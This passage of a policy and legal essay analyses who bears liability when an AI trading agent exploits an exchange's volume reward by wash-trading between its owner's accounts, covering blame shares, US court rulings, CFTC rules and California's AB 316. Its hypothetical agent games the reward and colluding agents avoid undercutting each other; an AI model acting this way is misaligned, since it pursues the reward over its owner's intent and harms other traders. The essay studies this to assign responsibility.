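Owners join a reward programme freely, and a person's deliberate act often matters more in assigning blame than the incentive behind it. If Ana tells her agent to trade between her own two accounts to collect a reward, she should bear most of the blame. But if she only told it to earn as much as possible, she chose the goal but not the method, which the agent found by following the reward. Some harms have no guilty owner. When two agents learn not to undercut each other, neither owner may have chosen or even noticed it, and the platform may be the only party that can change the rules that made it profitable.

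A platform can also say that it merely published a neutral formula, which everyone could read and which applied equally to every account, and that it told nobody to cheat. This answers a complaint of favouritism, but not one of carelessness. A reward of 0.25% when fees total 0.20% treats everyone alike, but it lets anyone profit by trading with themselves. Publishing the formula does help the platform's case, because outsiders can report flaws before they cause harm, but only if staff act on those reports.

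The unpredictability of agents is a harder objection. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI agent's reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that nobody can be sure what an agent is really optimising. A platform that has never seen an agent's prompt can hardly predict its behaviour better than the agent's developer can.

But a platform doesn't have to predict what any particular agent will do. If 5,000 agents join and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one finds it is

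1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Agents that share a model are not independent. It is more likely that none of them finds the loophole than if they were independent, but if one does, hundreds may find it together. Shared models are likely to be common, since Adoni reports that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with MCP connections allow Claude.

This reply could make platforms responsible for almost any harm, since anyone can foresee that something might go wrong. A fairer test is whether the platform could have worked out, from its own formula and other platforms' experience, that the harmful behaviour would earn more than the intended one. Wash trading easily meets this test when the reward exceeds the fees. The platform would have a good excuse if an agent did something harmful that earned no reward and that nobody had seen an agent do before.

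Users also consent to some risks, which is a convincing answer to an owner who loses money through an agent she chose, because she could have limited its balance or switched it off. Consent is a less convincing answer to Carla, who trades by hand. She accepted that she might trade against faster agents, but she can't see that two accounts have the same owner, so she can't avoid being misled by trades between them. Erin, whose contract on another platform depended on a price that Ana's agent moved, did not consent at all. A platform therefore owes more to other traders and bystanders than to agents' owners.

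The last objection is that platforms will stop paying for liquidity if they have to pay for the harm too. Whether this is right depends on what they have to pay for. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness that is useful here. Let B be the cost of a precaution, p the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

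B < pL.

Suppose a reward programme has a 40% chance each year of attracting abuse that costs other traders $200,000, an average of $80,000 a year. Linking accounts and delaying payments would cost the platform $30,000 a year and halve the chance. The platform should take these measures because they would save traders an average of $40,000 a year, more than they cost.

Now suppose the programme narrows spreads enough to save traders $400,000 a year, but earns the platform only $60,000. If the platform had to repay every loss, it would spend $30,000 a year on the precaution and an average of $40,000 on compensation. It would lose $10,000 a year and close the programme, even though the programme did far more good than harm. If it had to pay only when it neglected a reasonable precaution, it could take the precaution, keep $30,000 a year and leave the programme open.

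The objection is therefore a good reason not to make platforms repay every loss, but not to excuse carelessness. The unlucky can still be helped. If people trade 40 million contracts a year in the programme, a charge of a tenth of a cent on each would raise $40,000, enough on average to repay the remaining losses. Traders would still keep nine-tenths of what they saved.

### One case in three versions

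Felix sells a ready-made trading agent. Ana installs it, connects it to two accounts on an exchange and tells it to earn as much as possible. The agent trades the same contracts back and forth between the accounts, raising the price from 40 cents to 60. Carla sees the rising price and heavy trading, assumes other traders know something she doesn't, and buys 5,000 contracts at 60 cents. The fake trading stops, the price falls back to 40, and she has lost $1,000. Another 199 people each lose the same amount, bringing the total loss to $200,000.

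**The exchange merely permits agents.** It pays no reward and charges fees of 0.20% on each fake trade, so wash trading costs Ana money, and her agent can profit only by selling contracts to people like Carla at the false price. The exchange chose to admit agents but gave them no reason to wash trade. It owes Carla the same surveillance it would owe her if a person had made the trades, and it should answer for her loss only if it ignored clear signs of manipulation.

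**The exchange pays for quotes.** Ana's agent also earns $100 a day for keeping orders in the book. The payment may explain why the agent was trading this contract, but not why it traded with itself, since those trades earned no reward. The exchange is a little more responsible than it would be without the payment, because it drew agents to this contract and so should have watched the contract more closely. It also could have threatened to withhold Ana's reward.

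The answer would change if the quotes themselves had caused the harm. Suppose Carla buys 5,000 contracts because the order book shows that she could easily sell them again, and the paid quotes all disappear when news breaks. Ana and Felix may have done nothing wrong. If anyone failed Carla, it was the exchange, which paid for quotes and displayed them without requiring anyone to keep them in place. Her complaint would still be weaker than one about fake trades, because the orders were genuine while they lasted.

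**The exchange keeps paying for volume after a warning.** It pays a reward of 0.25% of the value of each trade, while the fees still total 0.20%. In March a researcher shows staff that anyone with two accounts can profit by trading with themselves. Staff find that a fix would cost $30,000 but leave the reward running because it makes the market look busy. In May Ana's agent discovers the loophole. Since the reward is a percentage of value, the agent also earns 50% more on each contract at 60 cents than it did at 40.

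All four premises are now true. The exchange wrote the reward, knew how people could abuse it, and turned down a fix that cost much less than the harm. Carla couldn't see who owned the accounts. Staff could have found the flaw without the warning by adding up the exchange's own fees, but since they were warned, they can't claim to have missed it.

The percentages below are one reasonable way to divide the $200,000. They are a judgment based on the assumption that Ana didn't know about the fake trades and Felix hadn't tested for them.

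| What the exchange did | Exchange | Ana | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted agents | 0% | 70% ($140,000) | 30% ($60,000) |
| Paid for quotes | 10% ($20,000) | 60% ($120,000) | 30% ($60,000) |
| Paid for volume after a warning | 60% ($120,000) | 20% ($40,000) | 20% ($40,000) |

Ana should always bear some of the loss, because she gave an agent two accounts and an open-ended goal and didn't check how it made money. She should also hand back any profit and reward, whoever was at fault. If she had ordered the fake trades herself, she should bear most of the loss in every version.

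Felix's share depends on how much he controlled. One update from him could have stopped his software from trading between a customer's own accounts, while Ana probably couldn't read the code. If he had seen the problem in testing and sold the agent anyway, he should pay more than she does. If Ana had instead built the agent herself from a general-purpose model, most of his share would pass to her. The model's provider would bear little responsibility, since it neither designed the agent nor knew about the reward. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, similarly expects responsibility to follow "capability, control and the ability to prevent harm".

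Dividing the loss fairly doesn't guarantee that Carla gets her money. If Ana has only $2,000, her victims in the last version will be $38,000 short. Some legal systems address this with *joint liability*, under which any responsible party may have to pay the whole amount and then try to recover the others' shares. The exchange would probably end up paying most of Ana's share. If it had merely permitted agents, it would have no share, and most of the loss would go unpaid. That is a good reason to require insurance or a deposit from agents' owners, but an exchange isn't responsible just because it can pay.

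### When a company is liable for what its users do

American courts are less willing to hold a company liable for its users' wrongs than this argument would require. Three Supreme Court decisions show how far they will go. None concerns trading, so the decisions illustrate how judges reason about the problem but do not settle how judges would treat a reward.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies whose software people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its illegal use and shows that aim through its words or actions. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) sets out the three kinds of evidence the Court relied on. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service known for illegal copying. They hadn't tried to filter out infringement,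 and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. The Court said the lack of filters would not have been enough on its own.

Like Grokster, the exchange that ignored a warning didn't block the abuse, and it wanted the volume. But the researcher's warning proves only that the exchange knew about the wash trading. Carla would still need evidence that the exchange meant to encourage it, such as an advertisement aimed at people who had collected rewards this way elsewhere, or an email welcoming the fake trades.

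*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that they had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use their platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, saying in a passage quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis that the companies had allegedly failed to do "enough" to remove the group's supporters and content, but had not intentionally given substantial help to the attack. Under the ruling, Courthouse News reports, courts should demand more evidence of intentional help when the connection between the help and the harm is weaker. An exchange that merely permits agents would have a strong defence under this reasoning.

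Payments make the comparison closer. Midpage's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) notes that the family also accused Google of sharing advertising revenue from some of the group's videos. The Court wasn't persuaded, partly because the complaint didn't give the amount, which might have been as little as $50. An exchange's records would show how much it had paid Ana, and for which trades. A reward for quotes would still have little connection with her wash trades, but a reward for volume would have paid for each of them. Even so, Carla would have to show that the exchange intended to help.

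The most recent decision makes it harder to hold a company liable on the grounds that it was warned. Between 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices accusing its subscribers of illegal copying. Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

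Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe copyrights (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). A copyright owner must show that the company either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this too narrow. She would have left room for aiding-and-abetting liability, but agreed that Cox hadn't intended to help anyone infringe.

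Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a continuing service. A company that sells a video recorder never sees the buyer again, but a service provider can learn which customers are breaking the law and decide whether to keep serving them. The criticism is even stronger for an exchange, which processes every order and can stop any account.

An exchange also earns its money differently from Cox. Copyright law has a separate rule, called *vicarious liability*, for a company that can supervise wrongdoing and profits directly from it. A lower court had cleared Cox under that rule because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An exchange usually earns a fee on every trade, including the fake ones. The rule would therefore count most against the exchange that merely permitted agents, since it collected 0.20% on every wash trade. The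 exchange that paid 0.25% for volume lost money on each one and gained only the appearance of a busy market. Copyright rules don't govern trading, but a rule based only on direct profit would miss the exchange that paid for volume, which is the worse of the two.

Unlike Cox and Twitter, Ana's exchange offered money for the harmful act itself. Carla's best argument may therefore be that the exchange itself was careless, whatever Ana did. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the exchange's disclaimer might limit any claim under Carla's contract.

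### When traders can sue an exchange

Section 22(b) of the Commodity Exchange Act gives people who trade on a licensed derivatives exchange a narrow claim for their losses if the exchange fails to enforce a rule it is required to enforce. They must prove that the exchange acted in bad faith and that its failure caused the losses.

Carelessness is not enough to prove bad faith. In *Sam Wong & Son v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a federal appeals court indicated that a trader could have a case if the exchange acted mainly out of self-interest or for another reason unrelated to proper regulation. An exchange might therefore be liable if it knew about Ana's trades and did nothing because it wanted the trading volume, but it would not be liable if it had only overlooked them.

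Carla would have to complain that the exchange didn't enforce its ban on wash trading, because Section 22(b) covers failing to enforce a rule, not writing a bad reward. The staff's decision to leave the reward running for the sake of appearances would help prove their motive. Erin would have no claim under this section, because she lost money on a different platform. The CFTC doesn't have to prove bad faith to penalise an exchange for failing to enforce its rules, but a penalty doesn't necessarily compensate anyone.

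Stock exchanges have a different protection, the regulatory immunity that came up in the City of Providence case. It lets them investigate and punish members without fear of private lawsuits, but it doesn't cover the products they sell. If the same distinction applied to rewards, Carla would do better to reverse her strategy and attack the reward as a commercial product, because the exchange would probably be immune from a claim that it had failed to investigate Ana. Immunity doesn't stop the SEC from taking action.

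Both protections make sense because staff who risked a lawsuit over every decision might suspend too many traders or avoid writing strict rules. But the protections rest on the assumption that an exchange is acting as a regulator, and an exchange that pays for volume has a commercial interest in not finding out that the volume is fake.

The CFTC addresses this conflict in its guidance to exchanges. They "bear special responsibility to regulate effectively, impartially" and with proper regard for the public interest, as the CFTC recalled in its August 2026 proposal on affiliated firms. Under the same guidance, they should be particularly alert to conflicts between their regulatory duties and their commercial interests. An exchange could follow this guidance by letting staff outside the trading business decide whether to suspend a reward after a warning.

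This passage supports a moral case for a platform's duty, but only a limited legal one. It comes from the CFTC's *acceptable practices*, which describe one way for an exchange to comply with the core principle on conflicts of interest. Carla can't sue an exchange just for ignoring them. They also don't apply to an unlicensed crypto platform, although its customers may need the protection more.

### Blaming the AI

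In California, a person or company sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026.

If Carla sued in California, Ana couldn't argue in defense that the agent had made the trades on its own, because she used it. Felix couldn't either, because he developed it. It's less clear whether the law covers the exchange. Accepting orders from other people's agents probably doesn't count as using those agents, but the law would apply if the exchange ran its own agent or used AI to decide which rewards to pay.

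AB 316 removes the defence that the agent acted by itself, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Ana could therefore say that no sensible owner would have expected the agent to trade with itself, and that the exchange had paid the agent to do so.

Federal law may be stricter with Ana, because the Commodity Exchange Act makes people strictly liable for their agents' acts. A federal appeals court called this a variant of the rule that employers are liable for what their employees do (*Rosenthal & Co. v. CFTC*, 1986, quoted in The Risk Desk, 2016). If the rule extends to software, Ana's ignorance wouldn't help her, and she would be easier to hold liable than the exchange that paid her, because Carla would have to prove that the exchange acted in bad faith. That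 would be almost the opposite of a fair result in the version where staff ignored a warning.

"The AI did it" is no defence for brokers and exchanges whose surveillance was inadequate, as Aristidou told Adoni. She thinks the first question in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, which would require records of the owner's instructions, the version of the agent, the data it received and any warnings or blocks. Carla would need the exchange's own records just as much, including the researcher's email, the estimated cost of a fix and the staff's reasons for rejecting it. A rule requiring only owners to keep logs would not cover this evidence against the platform.

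### What regulators and the industry propose

The CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, which includes representatives of finance, crypto and technology companies, discussed AI on 20 August 2026. Participants urged the CFTC to regulate conduct instead of particular models or tools, according to Cooley. One recommended keeping a responsible person or company identifiable, whether an order comes from an AI model or an older kind of algorithm. The same participant warned against repeating Regulation AT, an abandoned CFTC proposal that caused a dispute over access to trading firms' source code.

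Tom Sexton, head of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, likewise argued that it shouldn't matter whether an order comes from a spreadsheet or an advanced AI model, as long as regulators can identify who is behind it (Lothian, 2026, *CFTC's New AI Playbook*). Others feared that rules written only for AI would drive companies abroad. Mike Belshe, head of the crypto company BitGo, warned that collecting unnecessary personal data would create "regulatory honeypots" that attract hackers.

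The focus on conduct makes sense because a wash trade misleads Carla just as much if a simple script made it. A rule that covered only language models would soon be out of date and easy to avoid. But knowing who owns an agent helps mainly after the harm. In the version where the exchange pays for volume, the CFTC could identify Ana within an hour, and the reward would still encourage the next owner's agent to do the same. An identified owner also can't always step in. Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, of the Bank of England, said in June that human review of each action is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading.

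Many of the companies on the committee would also have to pay for stricter duties, so their agreement is weak evidence that identifying owners is enough. Their principle could also apply to platforms, since writing a reward and ignoring a warning are both conduct.

The CFTC returned to the subject on 28 October, in the first of a series of public forums on financial technology. One session considered whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade on people's behalf, and the agenda included no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The series belongs to the agency's Innovation Task Force, which, according to CFTC (2026), hosts public roundtables on technologies that are changing American markets.

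Selig, the CFTC's chairman, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency by *staking* ether, or locking it up to help run a blockchain, and spends the proceeds on groceries. He asked whether the developer of such a program would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. Existing rules depend on regulators being able to identify each participant and its role, according to his remarks in EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). He thought agents might give small traders risk-management tools that only institutions now have, but that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way. Selig promised a "grounded" approach that accounted for the risks and asked the industry for its views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded'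 Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports.

Selig reportedly asked about the developer, the agent and the customer. If an exchange paid the refrigerator for each trade, he would also need to ask about the exchange.

Others, including Inverso and colleagues, would put more responsibility on the design of the market. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question which legal institutions would give AI agents reason to behave well. At the August meeting, some participants wanted closer scrutiny of contracts whose outcome one person can influence. Participants disagreed over whether exchanges should be able to certify these contracts themselves, and Cooley describes a divide on this between traditional exchanges and newer prediction markets. Selig's planned changes to Parts 38 and 40 would also cover market design.

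A duty on design would apply to the exchange before anyone lost money, which neither section 22(b) nor AB 316 does. But it could also lead exchanges to produce long assessments that nobody uses. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. Before launch, an exchange would have to show that its reward doesn't pay for trades between linked accounts. It would also have to answer any credible warning within, say, ten business days by fixing the reward, suspending it or recording why the warning was wrong. The exchange that a researcher warned in March would then have had to respond weeks before Ana's agent found the loophole in May.
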